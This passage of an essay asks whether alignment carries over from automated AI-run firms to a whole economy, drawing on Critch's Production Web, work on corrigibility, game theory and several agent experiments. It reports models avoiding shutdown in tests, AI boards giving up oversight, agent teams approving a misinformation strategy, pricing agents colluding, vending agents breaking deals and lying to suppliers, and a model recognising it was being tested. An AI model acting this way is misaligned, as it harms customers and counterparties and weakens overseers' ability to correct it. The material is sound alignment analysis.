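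List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. No rule that treats all members equally and all propositions alike can produce a complete and consistent set of judgments from every possible combination of consistent members. Real groups therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements. They might talk until opinions converge, let the premises settle the conclusion, or give someone the authority to decide. Companies usually do the last, leaving the directors to keep the company's positions consistent.

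An economy has no directors. If robot companies plan to use more steel next year than steel companies plan to make, a higher price or a shortage will resolve the conflict by changing what each firm does, without anyone forming a view on the economy's behalf about how much steel there should be.

This doesn't prove that an economy can't have a goal, because firms in a market don't vote, and a rich firm has more influence than a poor one. If one firm came to own most of the network, its goals might well become the economy's goals, and the single-agent concepts would apply again.

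Some philosophers doubt that even firms and courts are agents. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that members vote strategically. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge 1 wants the defendant to go free. Judge 1 can falsely deny that the contract was valid. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and the case against the defendant fails with it. We have to explain the verdict by what the judges wanted, and treating the court as a reasoner would mislead us.

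The objection might be weaker for an automated firm if its designers could train the AI systems inside it to report their views honestly, but no one can do that for a whole market of rivals. Moen's dispute with List and Pettit is about organizations with a decision procedure, so neither side gives us much reason to think an economy has a goal.

### What it would mean for an economy to want growth

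People say the economy "wants" growth. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a way to test such claims. It counts a group as an agent if we can predict its behavior by treating its members' joint actions as a rational pursuit of some goal.

One of their examples is the actor-critic design, which is common in learning systems. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither tries to maximize the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does. A group can therefore have an objective that none of its members has, so we might miss an economy's goal if we looked for it only inside the firms.

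The test also has to exclude empty answers, such as that an economy is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a description like this yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either.

Alexander's steel and robot companies show how a more definite claim could fail. When they have 68 robots for every 100 units of steel, they can grow by 85% a period, as a single growth-seeking agent would. But when they started with 100 of each and used everything they could, they swung from far too much steel to far too many robots. A growth-seeking agent could have left about a third of the robots idle in the first period, made 185 units of steel and 126 robots, and grown steadily from then on. So the pair acts as if it wants growth only when its members coordinate well. "The economy wants growth" is a reasonable shorthand where it predicts what happens, including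 after something goes wrong.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* proposes a way to describe where an economy is heading without attributing a goal to it. The Production Web is an example of what the paper calls a robust agent-agnostic process. Such a process is robust, meaning it carries on when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic, meaning it doesn't much matter which participant does which job.

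Critch gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even though different people may lead at different times. Critch adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

A control loop keeps such a process going by pushing it back on course after a disturbance. In the Production Web, the loop is the competitive pressure to produce. In another of Critch's examples, which doesn't involve markets, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. A false alarm kills everyone whether the retaliation is automatic or carried out by human officers following their instructions.

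Critch decided not to call these processes agents because he thought the label would confuse more than it helped. The essay still sketches a definition for readers who want one, in which the agent's boundary cuts across those of its members and the agent tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one member. Critch's caution seems right, because calling competition an agent invites us to ask what it believes and whether we could reason with it. Competitive pressure can lead to a world without human workers, but it does not represent that world, so it fails List's conditions.

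The choice of description affects what people try to fix. Focusing on the agents suggests giving each of them a strong preference against human extinction, while focusing on the process suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. Critch thinks both views are useful, and compares them to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body. A robust process could also protect people, and Critch endorses a proposal for one in which companies would compete at finding ways to regulate AI.

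Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explained in a comment posted as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" means that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. To understand where an industry is going, he would look at whether it has monopolies or unions and how regulation works, rather than at what any one firm might do.

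The three versions of the Production Web can't count as evidence of robustness, because Critch chose how each of them ended. Better evidence would come from disturbing a real process. If a government closed the most automated firm in an industry and the rest went on automating at the same speed, that would suggest robustness. If management jobs disappeared first in one country and engineering jobs first in another, and both countries ended up with almost no human workers, that would suggest that the order and the firms involved made little difference. If one firm's resistance delayed automation across its whole industry for twenty years, that would be evidence against robustness. One of Critch's readers thought he had underrated this sort of friction in the stories, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time.

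Much of this follows from ordinary competition. Any economist would expect rivals to take over the customers of a firm that closes, and would expect a rule that binds every firm to cost each one less than acting alone would. So the concept adds few new predictions about markets. Its advantage is that it also covers cases without competition, such as the walkers.

To call a trend a robust agent-agnostic process, researchers need to say in advance what control loop sustains it. Otherwise, they could apply the term to any lasting trend after the fact. A proposed loop can then be tested. For example, if competitive pressure drives automation, protected monopolies should automate more slowly than firms with rivals. If they automate just as fast, something else is responsible, perhaps only that their owners like higher profits.

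Misidentifying the loop could lead to the wrong policy. Critch suggests easing competitive pressure. Gilbert expects particular kinds of market failure to cause trouble, and thinks governments may need new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Antitrust action usually increases competition, so the two positions are compatible only if the new grounds are about something other than preserving competition between firms.

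### Trying to help, and learning what people value

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The concept separates bad intentions from honest mistakes. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is intent-aligned, but one that books it to earn a commission is not. The difference matters because better information would fix the first assistant's mistake, but the second assistant needs different motives.

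A network of firms has no principal unless someone takes on the role, and as a control loop it doesn't try to do anything. If factories cover the farmland, we can ask whether any firm intended it and whether the result is bad for people, but not whether the network meant well. Intent is a concept that applies to each firm but doesn't apply to the network. Whether a network of well-meaning firms would be safe remains an open question.

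Learning human values means working out what people want from what they say and do, and then acting on it. This may carry over better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote *Human Compatible*, a book about building AI that learns people's preferences. Critch reports that Russell thinks a technological society has to solve this problem through its aggregate behavior to keep benefiting the people in it.

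Markets already provide a crude way to learn what people value. If people start paying more for rye bread, bakeries will make more of it, even if no baker understands why. The method is crude because richer customers have more influence and nobody can individually buy some of the things they value, such as a stable climate. The discursive dilemma is a problem here as well, since three people who each have consistent values may not have a consistent set of values as a group. A single AI system serving all three would have the same problem.

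The more serious weakness is that firms can learn what people want from prices only while people are spending. In the steel and robot economy without workers, prices didn't depend on anyone's tastes. As people's share of spending falls, prices increasingly reflect what firms need from each other. In a closed network that made no payouts, prices would contain no information about human wants. Firms might still know from good surveys what people liked, but they would earn nothing by acting on it.

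### Switching off an agent and stopping a network

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the standard account of corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015. A corrigible agent lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which would also follow malicious instructions.

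Corrigibility is difficult because an agent can usually achieve more of what it wants if it keeps running. Elliott Thornley proved a version of this for an agent that meets six conditions, most of them standard rules of rational choice. If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button, it will try to stop people from pressing the button.

Some AI systems have behaved this way in tests. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three leading models, Google DeepMind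 researchers eliminated the behavior by explaining how to comply.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist when it mattered, since nothing in the experiment was dangerous and most of the models showed little resistance. Thorstad answers Thornley's theorem with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Perhaps an AI system could likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request.

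Every firm in a network could be perfectly corrigible and the network as a whole could still be almost impossible to stop, because nobody can give an order to a market. Suppose a government orders a steel company to close, and the company complies at once. Its customers still need steel, so the price rises, and other companies expand or somebody starts a new one. The network is still making steel, even though no firm has resisted.

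*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires any successor an agent builds to respect shutdown too. It proves a limit on the probability of a violation for agents that copy themselves, provided the errors in their learning and planning are small enough. But when a steel company closes, the firm that replaces it is usually a rival that the company did not build. To cover such rivals, a government would have to impose the requirement on every new firm, perhaps as a condition for a license.

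Stopping a network therefore means closing many firms at once and preventing others from taking their place. Closing nearly all of them might not be enough. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a fully automated economy could double in about 1.2 years. At that rate, if the surviving 1% of a network included every essential kind of firm, it would grow back to the network's original size in about eight years.

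The alternative is to cut off something the whole network needs, such as grid power or a chemical that only two plants produce. Hordijk and Kauffman's simulated economies had a few weak points of this kind. A government that knew where they were in a real network would not need any firm's cooperation. This option might not last long, though, because firms have good commercial reasons to find second suppliers and build backup generators, which make the network harder to stop.

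People's dependence on the network also makes it harder to shut down. Turning off an AI system that schedules meetings does no harm, but turning off a network that grows the food and pumps the water would be dangerous, which is why the governments in version 1c of the Production Web would have had to fight their own citizens as well as the companies. Suppose people have six months of stored food and would need three years to get farms and mills running without the network. They could not carry out a threat to shut everything down, except perhaps in a catastrophe, so the threat would do little to correct smaller problems.

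Thorstad argues that whether an agent ought to shut down depends on the circumstances. This applies even more strongly to a network, because for most faults people would do better to replace one industry at a time, or change what the firms produce, than to shut down the whole network. The part of Soares and colleagues' definition that carries over best is the requirement to preserve people's ability to make corrections as the system develops. In an AI system, this ability depends on the system's dispositions, but in a network it depends on whether people still control something the firms can't replace and could live without the firms for long enough to use that control.

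## Whether aligned firms add up to an aligned economy

Composition is the question of whether a property of the parts also holds for the whole. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of light bricks can be very heavy. It is not obvious whether alignment carries over from firms to an economy the way color carries over from bricks to a wall. Even if every automated firm did exactly what its owners wanted, the network of firms might still be bad for those owners and for everyone else.

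Andrew Critch's Production Web scenario ends in human extinction even though each company's AI serves its board fairly well. Several readers doubted that both could be true and debated the point with Critch in the comments under the essay in 2021.

### The dispute over the Production Web

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began with the goal that Critch gives the companies, which is roughly "maximizing production". Shareholders don't want production for its own sake. If the AI running a steel company is aligned with its shareholders, where does that goal come from? Christiano accepted that competition would push an aligned company to automate, to trade with other automated companies and to invest about as efficiently as any rival. But at some point the shareholders would ask for their money, and an aligned company would hand it over. Competition affects how companies produce, and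 it leaves open what they do with the proceeds. (Christiano also thought that companies that paid people nothing would gain on the others only very slowly.)

Christiano also wondered why nobody in the story speaks up. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would notice that farmland and oxygen were running out, know that shareholders need both, and explain the problem to the board. It would also work as hard to secure food as the machines in the story work to secure electricity.

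Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it comes in degrees. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas one stays at one. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes an economy only if each of a million decisions has its own small chance of ruining everything and nobody can repair the damage. Most business mistakes are smaller and can be corrected, as when a firm that orders too much steel orders less the next month.

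A model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, described in *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), supports Critch better. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the sound ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, AI produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The small flaw spreads because it is hard to detect and helps the machines that have it multiply, and it might have stayed small if either feature were missing.

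Critch then described how a board could lose control of an AI that obeys it. At first, the directors meet regularly with the AI chief executive so that they can correct it. But the meetings slow the company down and rivals are holding fewer of them, so the directors tell the executive to act without meetings. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards stopped giving up oversight in this way, but they never agree to do so.

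Christiano disagreed that this was alignment. Christiano argued that an AI is misaligned if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or if it takes people's resources and doesn't return them when asked. Alignment research is meant to prevent this. Critch would have called such companies "imperfectly aligned" but agreed to say "misaligned".

So the two were partly arguing about a word. Another reader suggested that the real disagreement was about how much checking a good AI would need. If a small team can do the check in a couple of days, an AI that needs it is only slightly misaligned, and competition is mostly to blame when boards stop checking. If each check takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned from the start.

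Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, agreed with Christiano that the AIs in the story had failed their own users. She also argued that aligned AIs could solve the problem of cooperation themselves. If researchers learned to align single AI systems but not to make them cooperate, people could ask the aligned systems to design cooperative ones. Each system would also have its own reason to become more cooperative, as long as it assigned even a small probability to the others doing the same. Kosoy thought the question needed more research, but found it plausible that solving alignment for single systems would also solve cooperation.

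The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument about governments. Major powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much weaker than survival. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know that an unregulated race could kill them, and there are few enough major powers that they could strike a deal. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would lose control over technology this century by competing with each other, until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system.

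Critch's argument also required firms to be good at some kinds of bargaining. In his account, the parts of each company that deal with production cooperate so well with their counterparts elsewhere that they overwhelm the boards and governments above them. Christiano asked for an example, and questioned why competition would favor an American widget maker that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor, since it would lose business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. More broadly, he argued that companies can bargain successfully over something simple, such as output, but fail to bargain over something as hard to specify as human values.

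Critch's argument therefore requires bargaining to keep failing after honest advisers have told everybody what harm failure will do, but it doesn't require disobedient machines. Christiano has to show that an AI can stay faithful for long periods without supervision, at a price a competing firm would pay, and that boards would listen to its warnings. Kosoy's aligned AIs would have to work out how to cooperate before competition did lasting damage, and they would need a way to check that the others kept their promises.

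### Ten firms and a skipped review

To illustrate the bargaining failure, suppose ten firms each have an AI chief executive and a team of people who review its decisions. A firm that skips the review gains $5 million. But unreviewed decisions cause accidents on the power grid that all ten firms share, so each firm that skips the review costs all ten, including itself, $1 million each.

| Firms that skip | Result for each firm that skips | Result for each firm that reviews | Total for all ten |
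|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 | −25 |
| 9 | −4 | −9 | −45 |
| 10 | −5 | – | −50 |

A firm is better off by 4 if it skips the review, whatever the other nine do. If the others all review, it earns 4 by skipping and 0 by reviewing. If the others all skip, it loses 5 by skipping and 9 by reviewing. An executive that cares only about its own firm's owners will therefore skip, and so will the other nine, leaving all the owners 5 worse off than if every firm had reviewed. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, each executive has done the best it could for its owners on its own.

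Christiano's chief executive would presumably warn the board, but even if it correctly predicted the loss of 5, the directors would still do better by skipping. A warning helps only if it leads the ten boards to make an agreement that changes the payoff from skipping. To that extent the example supports Critch. But the owners in this example lose money, not their lives, and they still receive whatever their firms earn. Christiano's objection is much stronger against an extinction scenario, which would require the damage to keep growing while ten honest executives and their boards did nothing effective about it.

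A lot depends on who owns the firms. If one pension fund owned all ten, an executive aligned with the fund would weigh the total loss of 10 from skipping the review against the gain of 5, and would keep the review.

If the firms have separate owners, a promise to review won't work on its own, because each firm gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 4 for breaking the promise would make it work. The penalty could be a fine from a regulator or a deposit that the firm forfeits, but somebody must be able to check whether the reviews took place.

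Firms that face the same choice every month may not need a penalty. Suppose they all agree to permanently stop reviewing once any firm skips. A firm that skips then gains 4 once and loses 5 in every later month, so it comes out behind if it values next month's money at more than four-ninths of this month's. But the threat works only if the other firms notice the skipping, and carrying it out would return every firm to −5.

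An agreement among some of the firms can also be worth having. If six firms review and four skip, the six lose 4 each, which is better than losing 5, and the other four gain 1 each. A seventh firm wouldn't want to join, because it would go from gaining 1 to losing 3. A voluntary agreement could easily get stuck at six members, whose reviews benefit the other four firms more than themselves.

Kosoy's idea suggests a way around this. Each firm could commit to reviewing if all nine others have made the same commitment, and to skipping otherwise. A firm loses nothing by committing if another refuses, and if all the others have committed, committing turns its loss of 5 into 0. People often can't make such commitments believable, but Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that reading each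 other's programs can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. One way is for each player to submit a program that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical. Real firms would have to reveal trade secrets and prove that the program they showed is the one making their decisions.

But owners may not want cooperative AIs. A negotiator who is in no hurry to agree tends to get better terms, so an owner can gain by giving an AI tougher preferences than their own. Hadfield and Koh warn that if every owner does this, they could start a race to the bottom that destroys what they were bargaining over. Kosoy's AIs would choose to become more cooperative, but their owners might already have decided against it.

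Critch mentions competition law as one reason boards might fail to reach a deal. An agreement among ten rivals to hold reviews would raise their costs and slow them down, so authorities could reasonably ask whom it was meant to benefit. In the United States, ordinary price-fixing is illegal whatever the justification, while courts judge many other agreements by their effect on competition. Firms cannot rely on safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding by its members, and rejected its argument that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement about reviews would be easier to defend because the firms could still compete on price, but a cautious lawyer might advise against signing it. The firms can lawfully lobby together for a law requiring reviews, which would make the agreement unnecessary.

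*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of AI agents in markets, notes that competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach tacit collusion, in which firms settle on outcomes that hurt customers without agreeing to anything. Automated firms could then face less legal risk if they tacitly kept prices high than if they openly agreed to cooperate on safety.

Even a perfect bargain among the ten firms would protect only those firms. If the accidents harmed a town downstream instead of the shared power grid, each firm would gain 5 by skipping and lose nothing, so their executives would have no reason to negotiate.

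### Teams made of aligned agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether the alignment of individual AI agents carries over to teams of them. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model.

In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business proposal, such as a plan to help a regional bank grow and raise its profit margins. Each scenario came from a real enforcement action by a US agency. The bank scenario came from the case of Countrywide Financial, which reached a $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. In the team version, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one acting as communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of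 the same roles and simulated the discussion by itself. A separate AI model graded each proposal for business value and for how well it followed the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude.

The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coders approved each other's code. The first was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues could run the finished software on new data and count the false stories it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

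With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters judged 74 of the consultancy proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. On average, they gave the teams 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the AI grader's scores.

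The transcripts suggest two causes. First, dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that only searched the web or made financial projections did their part without considering them. Second, teams in the news task almost never combined the model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while single agents usually did.

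The other cause was that agents who saw a problem failed to correct the rest. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues' emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. In one software run, a coder devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues tried simple ways of adding reviewers, but these did not close the gap.

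Better training of the individual agents nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in two of the three kinds of work. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.142.

The GPT models showed no general gap between working alone and working in teams, although they did in a few scenarios. This is weak evidence that their alignment carries over to teams, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both settings and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for teamwork, including how to format an email. Opus 4.5 is the newest Claude model in the comparison, and Anthropic has since released several more.

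Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which ethics and business conflict. Any system that pursues the client's goal more effectively is likely to look less ethical on such tasks, so the results don't show that teams behave worse in everyday work. But an automated firm would face such conflicts regularly, and its owners would probably choose the more effective arrangement.

### AI agents running rival firms

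Unlike the agents in those teams, rival firms don't share a goal. Most experiments with them have been about prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a widely used design. Each firm has its own AI agent, which sets a price in each of 300 rounds. The agent is told to maximize long-run profit, and it sees the results of the previous 100 rounds and its own notes from the last round. Researchers then compare prices in the final 50 rounds with the price firms would reach if each maximized its own profit in a single round, and with the price a monopolist would charge.

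GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders. The agents did what their firms wanted, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

High prices alone don't show that the agents had learned to cooperate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* points out that collusion depends on what a firm would do if a rival undercut it. Members of a cartel must punish undercutting by cutting their own prices. Two agents that had never tried a lower price could charge just as much, but their high prices would collapse as soon as one of them tried it.

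Cooperation also gets harder with more firms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents instructed to be patient kept prices 36% above the competitive benchmark, while four kept them 11% above and five only 3%. In markets that mixed agents based on language models with agents that used Q-learning, a simpler trial-and-error method, the two kinds couldn't interpret each other's pricing and competed instead. That competition benefits customers, but the result weakens Kosoy's argument, because ten firms with different software would need to interpret each other's behavior to cooperate on safety, unless they could rely on contracts or readable code instead.

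Some experiments have produced something like the six-firm agreement. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had five firms, all run by GPT-4, choose how much to produce. In all three runs, the four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, kept the price up by producing less than the competitive amount. The smallest produced more than the competitive amount and profited from the higher price.

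A market of AI agents can also work badly without price-fixing. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and human traders usually trade close to the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that AI agents did so less reliably.

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs a simulated vending machine next to its rivals' machines for a year and tries to make the most money. In a July 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under human names and write to a "management" that never intervened. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

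Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. It sent Sol an angry email but decided not to report Sol because it considered undercutting to be competition, not fraud. When Opus then matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus.

Critch expected companies to bargain easily over simple things, and these agents did agree on a price floor without much difficulty. Keeping the agreement was harder, because breaking it was profitable and nobody enforced it. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus abandoned a deal with Kimi and waited a week before saying so. It also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices.

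Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models. Both findings could be correct, because an audit can accurately describe how a model usually treats the people it works for but poorly predict how it treats competitors it is trying to beat.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 started or entered a price-fixing deal in every one of its six arena games. The next version, Opus 5.5, considered colluding some thirty times and decided against it each time, but it still refused refunds to customers and lied to suppliers. After paying $1.35 for each soda, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had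 made the number up. Yet Opus 5.5 did better than other recent Claude models on nearly every measure in Anthropic's audit of about 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

So developers can remove one kind of misconduct and leave another, and improvements don't always last. Opus 4.8 mostly avoided the deceptive negotiating of earlier Claude models, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the behavior returned in Claude Fable 5. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

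The vending results suggest that firms can succeed without lying, so competition might not make the honesty of any particular model irrelevant. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model in the single-firm version of the test, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), relying on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, reports that GPT-5.5 used "clean" tactics when it beat Opus 4.7 in the arena in April. But GPT-6 Sol made 93% as much as Astra for about an eighth of the computing cost, so an owner comparing the two on cost might well choose Sol, even though it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs found lying to suppliers.

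Firms that are losing money may be a greater worry than those making it. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents. Many went bankrupt, often through ordinary failures to coordinate with one another. The pressure to recover losses affected which tools the agents chose, and some chose harmful ones such as the dark web. An agent that behaves well while its firm is profitable could therefore behave worse after rivals take the firm's customers.

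A weakness of all these simulations is that the AI may realize it is in one. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. A model that recognizes a test might be more honest than usual because it thinks somebody is watching, or less honest because it thinks nobody will get hurt. But misconduct also occurs outside simulations. When Bottleneck Labs gave seven models real money in a trial, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

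Market rules also affect how agents behave. In one experiment covered by the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. Overseers need to check more than agents' stated reasons. In another study in the survey, the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behavior still kept its prices above the competitive level.

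Zhang and Shang ran twelve worlds of six agents each, changing only the rule for who assigned the paid work. In six worlds, the agents elected a leader who could decide who got the work, and candidates made ten promises of work and traded work for votes three times. In the other six, the agents held the same elections but a computer assigned the work at random, and candidates made no such promises or trades. Testing any one agent alone would not have revealed this difference.

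## What it could mean for a whole economy to serve people

Someone who overpays for water because two vending agents fixed the price has an obvious complaint. Judging whether a whole economy has failed people is harder, because nobody owns it or gave it instructions. Calling a network of automated firms aligned or misaligned requires a standard for what counts as serving people.

An economy could serve people by maximizing the market value of what they consume. It could give people what they want, whether or not they can pay for it. It could let people change its course if they chose to. Or it could fit the values people would still hold after thinking them over. These standards mostly coincide in an economy full of workers and shoppers, but an economy of automated firms could meet some and fail others.

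### The market value of what people consume

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) imagines an economy in which no person makes or manages anything, and proposes that it should maximize consumption weighted by price. This is the sum of everything people buy, with each item counted at the price they pay for it.

The model has a list of goods and a list of production processes. As in von Neumann's model, running process i at a rate of 1 uses up a quantity a_ij of good j and yields a quantity b_ij. Nature also supplies some goods, such as land, at a rate e_j. If process i runs at a rate z_i, the amount of good j left over for people is

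c_j = e_j + Σ z_i (b_ij − a_ij)

where the sum runs over all the processes. A set of rates is feasible if no c_j is negative, because firms can't use more steel than there is. People buy whatever is left over at the prices p_j that clear the market, and the objective is the sum of p_j × c_j over all goods. Some goods never reach people because firms use them up completely. McAllester calls these internal goods and sets their consumer price to zero.

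The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich worked out in 1939 how to tell whether a plan of this kind could be improved. In McAllester's version, a plan is optimal if no small feasible change would raise the value of consumption at current prices. This is true exactly when every internal good can be given a price, called a shadow price, such that every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

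Suppose nature supplies 100 units of ore a day and a mill turns each one into a unit of steel. A bicycle takes one unit of steel and a stove takes three. The factories make 40 bicycles, which sell for $50 each, and 20 stoves, which sell for $150 each. If ore and steel both have a shadow price of $50, the mill and both factories break even, so the plan is optimal. If stoves sold for $180 instead, no price of steel would let both factories break even, since the bicycle factory breaks even at $50 and the stove factory at $60. Making three fewer bicycles and one more stove would then improve the plan, raising the value of consumption by $30.

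McAllester points out the irony that a Soviet planner's mathematics leads to a market. A planner who knew everything and many firms that each knew only their own costs could arrive at the same plan. This is encouraging for automated firms, which could certainly compare the price of their output with the price of their inputs. But the result assumes that firms accept market prices rather than set them. The vending agents that agreed on a minimum price for drinks violated that assumption, and were presumably aiming well above break-even.

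The theorem describes an economy at a single moment, without growth or invention, so it can't be used to decide how much firms should pay out and how much they should reinvest. In the steel and robot example, that choice determined whether the loop enriched its shareholders or gave people nothing. McAllester also assumes that doubling a process's inputs doubles its outputs. A real economy would have to search for better plans step by step, measuring prices as it went, and McAllester leaves open whether that search could go wrong in ways that hurt people.

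The zero price for internal goods also means that the condition for optimality can miss improvements, as McAllester acknowledges. Suppose a workshop could make a statue from two units of steel, and somebody would pay $200 for it. The same steel is worth only $100 as bicycles, so making the statue would be an improvement. But nobody sells statues yet, so their price in the model is zero and the old plan still counts as optimal. In the extreme case, a closed loop of firms uses up everything it makes and people get nothing. Every consumer price is then zero, so no small change raises the value of consumption at those prices, and the plan meets the condition even though the value of its consumption is zero.

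The objective also takes the distribution of money as given. If a billion people have $1 a day to spend and a thousand people have $10 million a day each, the thousand account for about 91% of all spending, and the economy will mostly make what they like. McAllester compares buying things to voting and concedes that the rich get more votes. He suggests the comparison would work better if everyone lived on the same basic income, but he leaves fairness out of his model.

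### What people want

Under a broader standard, a hungry person's wish for bread counts even if they have no money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, define alignment as how well a system satisfies people's individual or collective wants. They apply the definition to economies, cultures and states as well as AI systems. By this measure they consider today's economies fairly well aligned, though not necessarily just.

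Nobody can calculate this quantity the way a statistician could calculate the market value of consumption. People want incompatible things, and "individually or collectively" leaves open how to combine them. List and Pettit's voting results suggest there is no simple way to do so. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside reference point for measuring how aligned a society is. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. These measure influence, though, and people could have little influence and still get what they want.

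Kulveit and colleagues give a more useful account of why economies serve people at all. They use the term "explicit alignment" for people deliberately steering institutions by voting, boycotting companies, going on strike or refusing to work in certain industries. Implicit alignment is the tendency of an institution to serve people because it needs their work, custom or consent. For example, a cup of coffee depends on farmers, agricultural scientists, truck drivers and baristas, most of whom are acting in their own interest. They can buy coffee too, because other people will pay for their work.

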